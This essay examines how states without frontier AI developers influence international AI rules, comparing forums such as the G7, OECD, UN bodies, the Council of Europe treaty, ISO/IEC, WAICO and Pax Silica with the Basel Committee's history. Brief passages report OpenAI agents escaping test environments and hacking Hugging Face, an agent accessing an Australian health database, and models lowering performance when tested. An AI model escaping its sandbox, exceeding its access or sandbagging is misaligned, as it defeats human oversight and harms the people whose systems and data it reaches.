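# How states without frontier AI developers gain influence over international AI rules

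## Rules for advanced AI and the states that do not build it

International rules for artificial intelligence (AI) include treaties, technical standards, summit declarations and voluntary codes for companies. The most contested rules cover the most capable general-purpose systems, which can write software, answer specialist scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, develop these systems. People in almost every country use them, and faults or deliberate misuse can cause damage far from where they were developed. Most governments therefore have an interest in how these systems are regulated, even though no company in their country makes them.

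Governments without frontier AI developers may have little time to influence the rules for advanced AI. At the launch of a UN scientific report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, saying that their influence over the result shrinks as the technology advances without common rules (UN News, 2026). The problem is older than AI. For decades, states outside a small group of financial powers have applied banking and securities rules that others wrote, and some of them eventually gained a role in writing those rules.

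### Who counts as outside the frontier

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time, so a model drops out of the class as better ones arrive. Lawmakers usually set a numerical threshold instead. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on transparency for large developers, sets it at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Korea uses 10²⁶, but adds two further conditions, on how advanced the model is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations therefore falls into the EU's stricter class but outside Korea's, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out. A US federal executive order of June 2026 sets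 up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), so other governments may never see how Washington decides which models to designate.

A non-frontier state is one where no developer of frontier models has its headquarters, which describes nearly every member of the United Nations. A middle power is a non-frontier state with enough market, industrial or diplomatic weight to affect how governments write or apply the rules. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what "middle power" means, and writers on AI have often used it for the richest economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop wealth as a criterion because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers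 anywhere. They define an AI middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model, but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it leverage over how companies deploy the model and what they must demonstrate about it. A lever is something a state controls that others need or want, and that it can offer, withhold or attach conditions to.

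France and Canada are borderline cases. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, and both companies train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still count both countries as middle powers, because outside estimates as of 30 July 2026 put the two companies' models below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That classification may not last. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that pace, a company that had reached 10²⁵ operations would cross 10²⁶ in about a year and a half. It could still be just as far behind the leaders, in which case its home country would remain a non-frontier state under the relative definition.

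Even a developer behind the frontier is a diplomatic asset. Tanner and colleagues report that France invited Mistral's executives to the G7 summit it hosted in June 2026, along with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also report that Cohere's Aidan Gomez sits on a new UN-backed commission of heads of state and technology executives.

The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's frontier models, has its headquarters in London, but its owner is an American company. Britain is a frontier state if the laboratory counts as the developer. If the parent company does, Britain falls outside that group, and Schwab and colleagues include it among their twenty jurisdictions. The parent is the better test for a study of influence, because it makes the final decisions on investment and release, and influence depends on which government can compel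 the company that makes them. Still, Britain has legal authority over the laboratory's premises and staff, unlike Chile or Kenya.

### How few countries hold the means

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts at the General Assembly's request, finds that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and those elsewhere 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models, so companies, not governments, make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

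Pilz and colleagues found the same shares of computing power, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, in a dataset that runs to March 2025. By their own estimate, it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they think the distribution is broadly representative. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and chip production data instead, also finds a large US lead. It puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. That would leave some 18% for everyone else, nearly twice the panel's 10%. Little of this is in older computing powers such as Germany, Japan and France, which now play marginal roles, according to Epoch AI.

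A government also does not necessarily control the data centres on its territory, because customers can rent the machines from abroad and the owner is often foreign. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share that non-frontier states effectively control is probably smaller than either estimate of the share located on their territory.

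The United Nations panel reports that most governments, even in advanced economies, also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. It cites a count, published in 2025 by the UN's trade and development body, of 118 countries that took no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That count predates the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, where all 193 member states had a seat. The panel's broader concern remains that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

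### Three bodies that write rules for the world's finance

Finance has long had the same imbalance. Its rules come largely from standard-setting bodies, which are international groups of authorities that agree on common rules, usually without a treaty. These rules are soft law, meaning that they are not legally binding but states may follow them because of market, peer or political pressure. States that help write a standard are called rule-makers, and states that apply a standard written by others are called rule-takers.

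The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors. It is best known for its standards on capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must hold against losses. Its charter states that its decisions have no legal force, and national authorities must write the standards into their own law. The committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial regulator, KNF. Poland is not one of the 28 but applies the Basel rules through EU law. The chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* describes the standards as informal law that countries outside the committee also widely implement. More than 100 countries adopted the committee's first capital accord, of 1988.

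The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation in its "Recommendations", which are not a treaty. It has about 40 members, but some 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most through regional sister bodies. Members check compliance through peer review, assessing one another's laws and how well they work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says that many states outside the full membership adopt the standards because they see them as in their own interest. That account somewhat understates the pressure on these states, since the FATF also publishes lists of jurisdictions with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business there.

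The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the regulators of stock and bond markets and investment funds. Its principles, too, take effect only when national regulators adopt them. Regulators from well over 100 jurisdictions belong, so nearly all the jurisdictions that apply the principles are members. *Perspectives on the Governance of Global Financial Regulation* (Griffith-Jones, 2009) describes how, within the organisation, however, the important initiatives came from a Technical Committee of rich countries. Even after Brazil, China and India joined in 2009, that committee had members from only sixteen jurisdictions, and Korea was not among them.

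### How far the comparison holds

As in finance, the rules for AI are technical, so expertise can earn an outsider a hearing that size alone does not. Harm also crosses borders in both fields. Ho and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argue that national regulation alone may therefore fail to manage AI's risks even at home, and they name the FATF as one precedent for an international body on advanced AI. They also describe how a small group of like-minded states decides faster but may find it harder to enlist others later, a trade-off that shaped the Basel Committee.

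A closer parallel is that, before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators let large banks rely on their own models of risk. Griffith-Jones argues that several developing countries distrusted that approach because they had lived through financial crises of their own, and that their presence in the Basel Committee might have improved its rules. The claim about the rules is counterfactual, and it appears in a paper for the Commonwealth Secretariat, whose members had long pressed for seats. But the mechanism is plausible, and something similar could apply to AI. According to the United Nations panel, AI companies largely design the methods used to evaluate the safety of their own systems. States with no developer to protect have less reason to accept that arrangement.

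The comparison with the Basel rules is weakest on enforcement. A country that had no part in writing those rules still has banks that its supervisor can license, inspect and order to hold more capital, so it can enforce a Basel standard at home. A non-frontier state that adopts a standard for training or releasing frontier models has no domestic developer to apply it to. In the words of Schwab and colleagues, it must govern models built by companies "it cannot license or tax". That is close to the truth for a small market but overstated for the EU, whose AI Office can demand information from foreign developers and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

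The two home governments consequently matter more in AI than any two governments do in banking. Soft law on banking works because national supervisors turn it into binding rules. Tanner and colleagues report that the American order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days of voluntary access before release and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. State laws such as California's bind developers but require much less than a bank licence does. Even if a non-frontier state got exactly the international standard it wanted, there might be no federal authority in Washington ready to apply it.

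FATF members can put pressure on outside countries because they control access to the financial system. Ho and colleagues suggest equivalents for AI, such as making access to the technology or to computing power conditional on taking part. But the United States and China have the most to withhold, so these measures would put pressure on states without frontier developers rather than on the frontier states. Ho and colleagues also suggest restricting imports of AI from countries that fail an international certification, which is more useful to a non-frontier state with a large market.

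Finally, banking rules rest on quantities that supervisors know how to check, even though banks dispute the risk weights. AI has no agreed equivalent of the capital ratio. The United Nations panel warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and lower their performance. A standard that takes years to negotiate may also describe models no longer in use. The history of financial rules is therefore a better guide to how outsiders join negotiations and change a text than to what happens afterwards.

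### Four steps of influence

A four-step scale distinguishes a seat at a summit from a change in a company's behavior. Governments tend to present both as the same kind of success.

| Step | What the state achieves | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | A seat, a right to speak or a channel for written comments | Membership lists, speeches, submissions |
| Setting the agenda | A body takes up a problem because the state raised it | Work programmes from before and after the proposal |
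| Changing the text | A standard, treaty or declaration contains wording it would otherwise lack | Successive drafts, negotiators' accounts |
| Changing what developers do | A company tests, releases, restricts or documents a model differently | Company policies, test reports, differences between markets |

The UN's Global Dialogue shows how far being heard can be from having influence. Every member state was heard, and the consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank help with building national capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That priority had a place on the agenda because one of the dialogue's four themes was the AI divide, but so many governments shared it that no single one can claim the credit. Tanner and colleagues' account of the meeting records no change in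 any developer's conduct. The gap was more settled at IOSCO before 2009, when nearly every securities regulator could be heard but a few set the agenda.

Influence over a text is the easiest kind to overstate. If a state asks for something Washington already wanted, its wording will appear in the final document and it may claim the credit. The evidence is stronger when a more powerful state wanted something else and gave way, or when a draft changed soon after a state made a proposal that nobody else had made. Wording agreed at one meeting can also disappear by the next. In May 2026 the G7 updated the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a code for advanced AI that began under Japan's presidency in 2023, but a month later the leaders did not mention the process in their own texts.

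A state does not have to take the steps in order. One with a large market may change what developers do through its own law, without any international text. Helping to write international declarations, even several of them, may not change developers' behavior. Only the last step, a change in what developers do, alters the models that people use. It is also the hardest to prove, because companies seldom explain which government's request, if any, led them to act.

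## Choosing where to act: the bodies that shape AI rules

AI has no equivalent of the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, for a government to join if it wants a say over frontier models. As of December 2026, at least ten forums dealt with part of the subject, and few foreign ministries have the staff to follow them all. A diplomat who spends a year on a declaration that no regulator or developer reads has been heard but has not influenced the rules.

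Several of these forums are long-standing bodies that took up AI. The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, compares policies and issues recommendations. ISO and IEC are non-governmental federations of national standards bodies that publish technical standards for industry. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI.

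Other bodies are about a year old or less. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, and in June 2026 it gathered signatures for a statement on "AI opportunity".

| Forum | What it decides | Who may join | How it decides | United States and China | Force of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
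| G7 and its Hiroshima Process | Leaders' declarations; a code and reporting framework for AI developers | Seven states and the EU; the host invites guests | Consensus | US a member, China outside | Political; companies report voluntarily |
| OECD | AI principles and definitions | 38 members; other states may adhere to the principles | Consensus | US a member, China outside | Non-binding recommendation |
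| UN Global Dialogue | Exchanges views on four themes | All 193 UN members | Discussion without votes | Both take part | None of its own |
| UN scientific panel | Annual reports on the evidence | Forty individual experts; states hold no seats | The experts agree a text | Neither government has a seat | Advisory |
| UN Security Council | Responses to threats to peace | Five permanent and ten elected members | Nine votes and no veto | Both permanent, with vetoes | Can bind all states; on AI it has held debates and briefings |
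| Council of Europe convention | Duties on AI, human rights and democracy | Its negotiators may sign; others need the parties' unanimous consent | Treaty text, then a conference of the parties | US signed in 2024 but is not a party; China outside | Binds states that ratify |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Technical and management standards | National standards bodies | Vote, one per country | Both take part | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires compliance |
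| WAICO | Cooperation, access to AI, common technical standards | States that sign its agreement; 38 founding members | A Council of members | China the host, US outside | Treaty-based body, still being set up |
| Pax Silica | Priorities for technology supply chains | Partners that join the US-led declaration; 24 signatories | Signatories endorse a common declaration | US leads, China outside | Non-binding, with some US funding |
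| AI Opportunity statement | A pro-growth approach to AI policy | 35 signatories | Signatories endorse a common text | US leads, China outside | Non-binding |

A state can narrow its choice of forum by asking four questions. Is the rule it cares about still open? Can it join with the right to do more than listen? Does the forum commit the governments that have authority over the developers, which for frontier models are those of the United States and China? Will anyone outside the forum use the result in a law, a purchasing contract or a company's own procedures? No forum in the table does well on all four. The ISO/IEC committee comes closest, but its standards are voluntary and slow to write.

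### What Washington and Beijing will accept

The American position was consistent in 2026. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented the AI Opportunity text as an alternative to approaching AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Three months later, the administration had to defend that view before the UN Security Council.

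France held the UN Security Council's rotating presidency in September and called a ministerial meeting on frontier AI for the 23rd. This was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Korea had presided over a broader debate on AI a year earlier, as the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) shows. To bring the subject within the Council's remit, France argued that AI spreads cyber, biological and chemical expertise that people can use for harm. Its case had become stronger in July, when autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

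Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the invited experts made fairly specific requests. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify compliance.

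Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China instead called for shared governance, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework.

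China risks little by its stance while Washington objects to the whole idea, because Beijing need not say which limits it would accept on its own developers. The organisation it founded offers little evidence of those limits, since none of its main listed functions would stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists these functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software.

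Yet that same week, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with a round scheduled for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same account from the Chinese side. The announcement came three days after the Security Council meeting, but France has only a weak claim to credit for it, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

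So the frontier states will accept a narrow security arrangement, at least between themselves. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A channel between Washington and Beijing gives Australia no right to be warned of such incidents. Other governments could ask to be notified when an incident affects them. That would be a much smaller request than global governance, and harder for Kratsios to refuse on the grounds he gave.

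The Council is unlikely to impose such a duty, since either frontier state could veto it. Its ten elected members serve two years and preside for only a month or two. For them, as for France in September, a realistic aim is to put a problem on the agenda.

### Where the text is still open

The Hiroshima Process reaches companies more directly than most work between governments. The OECD runs its reporting framework, under which developers publish answers to a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, secure their models and inform the public. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the G7 leaders did not take up the process at their June summit in Évian, and the United States takes over the presidency in 2027, so they seem unlikely to give it a stronger mandate soon. A state that wants to add a question to the questionnaire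 would do better to work through the OECD.

Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders at Évian issued nine declarations, including one calling for a safer digital space for children, and discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. A government could still make a new proposal on incidents, because the subject has support in the G7, among the developers and in the US–China agreement, and Bengio was still asking for a common definition in September.

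Governments have little time to influence AI rules at the UN. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has so far mandated no session after that. In a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, some participants saw the first session as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. Both views can be right. A government that only spoke at the first session in Geneva would need to bring a specific text to New York and circulate it months ahead.

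The scientific panel has a three-year remit, longer than the dialogue's. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they said it would politicise the evidence. States can still use the panel's findings. For example, a smaller state without its own testing laboratory can cite its reports to challenge a developer's account of its own model. The panel is also preparing shorter briefs on subjects that include child safety and how well governance instruments work in practice.

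The G20 may offer a larger opening. Both frontier states belong to it, as do Korea and Canada, and Britain takes the presidency in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to the discussions and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block that plan. Even so, a host has more use for proposals while it is still writing its agenda.

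Pax Silica is an example of states joining a framework late. The United States launched it with a declaration in December 2025, and ten of its 24 signatories joined only in June 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the EU was one of the ten, after France had at first opposed joining. The EU, a market of some 450 million people, thus became a rule-taker in a framework that Washington had designed.

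### Getting in: the Council of Europe negotiation

Membership rules can matter more than a state's size. States cannot apply to join the G7. France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions in 2026, but guests, unlike members such as Canada, cannot hold up a declaration. The OECD is more accessible because a state can adhere to its AI principles without becoming a member, as Argentina and Brazil have.

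The Council of Europe let eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Israel, negotiate its AI convention alongside its members. The non-members did not have to promise to sign it.

The main dispute became how far the treaty should cover private companies. A January 2023 draft applied to AI activities by both public bodies and private actors. According to press accounts of the talks, American negotiators wanted binding duties only for public authorities, with each government free to decide about the private sector. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies.

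The final text is a compromise much closer to the American position. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) applies the treaty's duties to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts", but it chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and declares its choice. The United States could therefore ratify without applying the treaty's detailed duties to a company that develops a model for its own customers.

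The successive drafts are good evidence that negotiation changed the text, but weaker evidence about who changed it, because the decisive drafting took place behind closed doors and more than one delegation wanted flexibility. Middle powers should also be careful about drawing encouragement from this case, because it involved a frontier state protecting its companies. The Americans had a strong outside option (what a state can do if it gets no agreement) because they could leave, and the Europeans badly wanted their signature. Canada or Mexico could have made the same threat, but with much less effect.

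The Europeans agreed to narrow the treaty's scope to secure American participation. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified the treaty, and the concession still applies to every party. A middle power in this position could ask for a time limit, so that a weaker clause lapses if the state that demanded it has not ratified by a given date.

Taking part in the negotiations also let smaller outsiders sign the convention on the same terms as European states, as Canada and Japan did in February 2025. Korea did not take part, so it can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if all the existing parties agree to invite it.

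### Whether anyone else uses the result

A text without legal force can still influence law if other rule-makers copy it. The OECD revised its definition of an "AI system" in November 2023, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention use wording very close to it. Governments that helped draft the definition affected which products fall under laws elsewhere, and their work probably mattered more than most summit declarations.

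ISO and IEC standards spread through trade rules and contracts. World Trade Organization members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Companies also write standards into contracts. A clause agreed by a standards committee can therefore bind a supplier in a country whose government did not review the draft.

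The voting rules help states without AI companies because each participating country has one vote, whatever the size of its industry. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If 36 countries vote, ten can block a draft by voting against it.

But experts in working groups write the standards long before the vote. Large companies can pay staff to attend for years, while a small standards body may send one person or nobody. A ministry that wants influence here would do better to fund two engineers for three years than to instruct a delegate how to vote. This influence is also limited by what the standards cover. ISO/IEC 42001, this committee's best-known AI standard, sets out how organisations should manage their AI work, and a developer can meet it without passing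 any particular test for dangerous capabilities.

### Small clubs and universal bodies

A state has more influence as one of seven members of the G7 than as one of 193 in the UN. When a small group works by consensus, each member can insist on a sentence or strike one out, and officials who meet often learn what the others are willing to trade. Small groups also move faster. These are strong reasons for a middle power that already belongs to one to start there.

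The same consensus rule gives the United States a veto over all G7 and OECD work on AI. When the United States favoured international codes, as it did when the Hiroshima code was drafted in 2023, a G7 or OECD agreement could commit the government closest to most frontier developers. Under the present administration, a G7 text that constrains developers will either fail or be cut back. No group that excludes China can commit Chinese developers, whose openly released models are used in many middle powers.

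Universal bodies have the opposite weakness. Both frontier states attend the Global Dialogue, but the United States sent a working-level official in July and the meeting could not bind anyone. These bodies do, however, let states without frontier developers hold leadership roles. The permanent representatives of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, a role that a club of AI powers probably wouldn't give either country. A chair who manages consultations can affect which proposals other delegations take seriously.

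Wording agreed in a small club can also move to a wider forum. OECD members adopted their AI principles in May 2019. In June, G20 leaders endorsed principles drawn from that text, so China accepted wording it had not drafted. This worked partly because the principles were general and committed governments to little. A rule requiring tests before release would meet more resistance. Still, a state that belongs to a club like the OECD can sensibly agree precise wording with a few governments first, then take it to a forum that includes China.

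For a state that belongs to none of the clubs, the better places to start are the standards committees, the OECD's arrangements for non-members and the UN. A state can also gain influence through the AI summits if it can host one, or through the network of AI safety institutes if it can test AI systems.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

A state can hedge by joining several forums, with little downside for most of those in the table. The two newest groupings are different because each is backed by a state with frontier AI developers.

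WAICO has grown quickly. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Vietnam, Brunei, Togo, Iran and Sudan signed on 31 July, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

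Signatures are an early measure of support and tend to overstate it. Still, founding members may have a real chance to shape the organisation, including which technical standards it takes up first. Its Council takes decisions and can set up working groups, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. But China proposed and hosts the organisation, and most other members have far less AI expertise than China.

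Pax Silica offers more immediate benefits. The State Department has announced funding for a system to speed shipments of chips and critical minerals. The funding covers about three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The system begins with Panama's ports and customs service, and Tanner and colleagues report that other members may follow if the trial succeeds.

Kazakhstan signed both the Pax Silica declaration, at the Washington summit of 25–26 June, and the Chinese-led agreement, about three weeks later. Joining both makes sense for a country that has minerals to sell, borders China and is interested in American chips. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, so it did not legally prevent Kazakhstan from signing the Chinese-led agreement.

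On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. Under the draft, as Brookings describes it, a state that signs the Pax Silica declaration cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China, but WAICO was the immediate target. The letter was undated, Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send it, and the department declined to comment. The draft is evidence of what some American officials wanted, but it is not settled policy.

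Brookings worries that the wording could also cover projects among middle powers that have nothing to do with Beijing. Read plainly, it covers only initiatives that both duplicate Pax Silica and conflict with it. A joint scheme by Europe, Japan and Korea to buy AI chips might qualify, but an ISO standard or the OECD's principles are unlikely to. However, Washington would decide what qualifies, and it can back its reading with export licences and access to technology whether or not the declaration is binding.

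Such an exclusivity demand would weaken a middle power's outside option. Kazakhstan can bargain with each side partly because it might do more with the other, and a state that has promised to stay in one camp loses that leverage. The risk is greatest for countries that rely heavily on American chips and models, so it is greater for Korea than for Laos.

WAICO's Council may grant observer status to non-member states, which would let a government follow the standards work without joining. An American official could still object, but would find it harder to call observer status a conflicting commitment. A government already in both groups could ask the State Department, in writing, which obligations the department considers incompatible. Until the department answers, the government has little reason to resign from either group.

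## Entering a closed club and using the seat: the Basel Committee

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of rich economies, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of a West German bank left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. Canada had a seat from the start. Over the next 34 years the committee admitted only one more country, Spain, so Korea, Australia, China, India and Brazil remained outside.

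Under the committee's 1988 capital accord, a bank had to hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, in which each loan counted according to the borrower's presumed risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and required $8 of capital, while a loan to the government of an OECD country required none. Korea, which had no seat on the committee when it set this rule, did not join the OECD until 1996. Until then, a foreign bank that lent dollars to the Korean government had to hold capital against the loan, unlike a bank that lent to the government of Turkey, an OECD member.

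### Why Korea and Taiwan followed

Korea and Taiwan adopted the accord anyway. In *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, Chey (2007) argues from the two countries' record that their regulators acted mainly because they feared foreign authorities would shut out banks from countries that did not comply. This disputes the common explanation that governments adopt a recognised standard without being forced to, because investors and trading partners favour banks that meet it. Market pressure did not secure compliance afterwards either, and the two countries' own regulators had to make their banks meet the ratio.

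The fear was reasonable. Walter (2019), in *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting*, cites a prominent argument that the United States used the accord against Japan by threatening to exclude Japanese banks from New York and London. Taiwan also had a good deal to lose because it had 80 overseas banks in 1995, by Chen's (2015) count.

Korea and Taiwan both depended on exports and had banks abroad, so their motives may not hold for every adopter. DEGRP's *Navigating global banking standards*, a research brief on developing countries, finds that non-members took up the later Basel rules mainly because politicians wanted to signal openness to foreign investment and banks wanted to expand abroad. The second reason is close to Chey's. As for the first, the signal works only if investors notice it, which is doubtful. Walter reviews studies that find at best a weak link between banks'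 scores on Basel measures and their credit ratings or market values. Finance ministry officials in financially vulnerable emerging countries told him much the same.

Jones and Zeitz find that implementation of the second and third Basel accords is "shallow and highly selective" in most countries outside the committee. The number of countries that adopted the 1988 accord, 100 or more, is therefore a poor measure of how many banks changed their practices.

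In Chey's account, Korea adopted the Basel standard because foreign regulators could refuse entry to banks that didn't meet it. A standard for frontier AI would spread the same way only if a regulator in a market that developers need could turn away companies that ignore it.

### How the committee opened

Outsiders had asked for a larger role well before 2009, but had not gained seats on the committee. In November 2000, experts from eleven emerging countries formed a group to offer an alternative to the G7 and Basel Committee's view of financial reform. The group criticized how few emerging countries had a voice in the main institutions, but Walter reports that this had little impact. Central banks in Asia and the Pacific also suggested a rival committee, with support from Hong Kong's monetary authority. Andrew Crockett, who ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the committee's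 host, helped to prevent this through personal diplomacy and by opening offices in Hong Kong and Mexico. The BIS had already let in China and seven others in 1996.

Large American and European banks failed or needed rescue in 2007 and 2008. In November 2008 the United States hosted the leaders of the G20, which includes the biggest emerging economies, in Washington. The leaders called on the major standard-setting bodies to review their membership.

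The Basel Committee responded on 13 March 2009 by inviting Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia to join, and its chairman, Nout Wellink, cited the leaders' call. On 10 June it invited the five remaining G20 countries (Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey) along with Hong Kong and Singapore. Membership grew from 13 countries to 27 jurisdictions in three months. The new members' central bank governors and heads of supervision also joined the body that oversees the committee.

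The EU has since become a member in its own right, bringing the total to 28. When Walter wrote, Chile, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were observers, and none of the 2009 entrants had left or threatened to leave.

At least three changes helped the outsiders at about the same time, and they explain different parts of the result. One was that the old members lost their best argument for keeping others out. Before 2009, according to Walter, the committee often defended its narrow membership by arguing that countries whose firms dominate global finance deserve a privileged place in regulating it. That was hard to maintain after those firms had nearly brought down the world economy. But this does not explain why Indonesia got a seat and Malaysia did not.

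The committee also wanted its standards applied more widely, and in its June announcement it cited better implementation of the coming reforms as a benefit of the larger membership. This is the weakest of the explanations, because the newcomers had been applying Basel standards for years (India since 1992), as had many countries that were not invited.

The G20's authority best explains who joined the committee and when. The fourteen new members included all twelve G20 countries that had been missing. The committee's senior staff official at the time told American Banker, in *Basel III point man answers critics of the capital rules*, that "it made sense to align our membership with the G-20". The same G20 call preceded IOSCO's admission of Brazil, China and India that February. The other two new members, Hong Kong and Singapore, were probably invited as major financial centres.

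Korea got its seat through a group it had joined in 1999 for other reasons, without having to pass an examination. A middle power cannot control when a crisis comes, but it can already belong to the group that leaders turn to when one does. A failure by the leading powers does not always lead them to admit other countries. After the AI break-ins of 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel for just the two of them.

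### Arriving after the draft

How much a new member can change depends partly on when it joins. In *Timing as a source of regulatory influence*, Lall (2015) examined who won and lost in the second and third Basel accords. He compared three rival theories: that the largest states impose their preferences, that big banks win by threatening to move elsewhere, and that those who join the work first shape what follows. He used process tracing, checking drafts, press releases, lobbying papers and interviews to see whether events unfolded in the order and manner each theory predicts.

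The main dispute over the second accord, Basel II, was whether large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. The Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for the world's largest banks, pressed for this in November 1997, before negotiations began. The committee's first draft, in 1999, covered the idea in a few paragraphs. In mid-2000 the committee's working group on credit risk began working informally with the institute to develop the idea, and the second draft, in 2001, set it out in detail.

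Most other interested parties learned of the plan only from that second draft. South Africa's banking association objected that bigger banks would gain options that smaller ones could not afford. In 2002, five large developing countries protested at a committee meeting, and the chairman, William McDonough, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The plan changed little before it was published in 2004. A committee study later found that banks using the advanced models would need up to 26.7% less capital, while banks on the simpler method would need 1.7% more.

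Lall gives two reasons why early proposals stick. Officials do not want to discard years of technical work. They also answer to no electorate, so they have little reason to block a text late in the process on behalf of people at home. Neither reason is specific to banking, so early proposals for a long technical standard for testing AI models would be similarly hard to change. A government that first comments at the public consultation would be in roughly the same position as South Africa's banks in 2001.

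The evidence that the large banks got what they wanted is strong for Basel II but more debatable for Basel III. Basel III raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%. Lall treats this as a success for banks that had predicted economic damage from anything tougher. But Basel III also added a buffer of 2.5 percentage points on top, so requirements tightened by more than the increase in the minimum.

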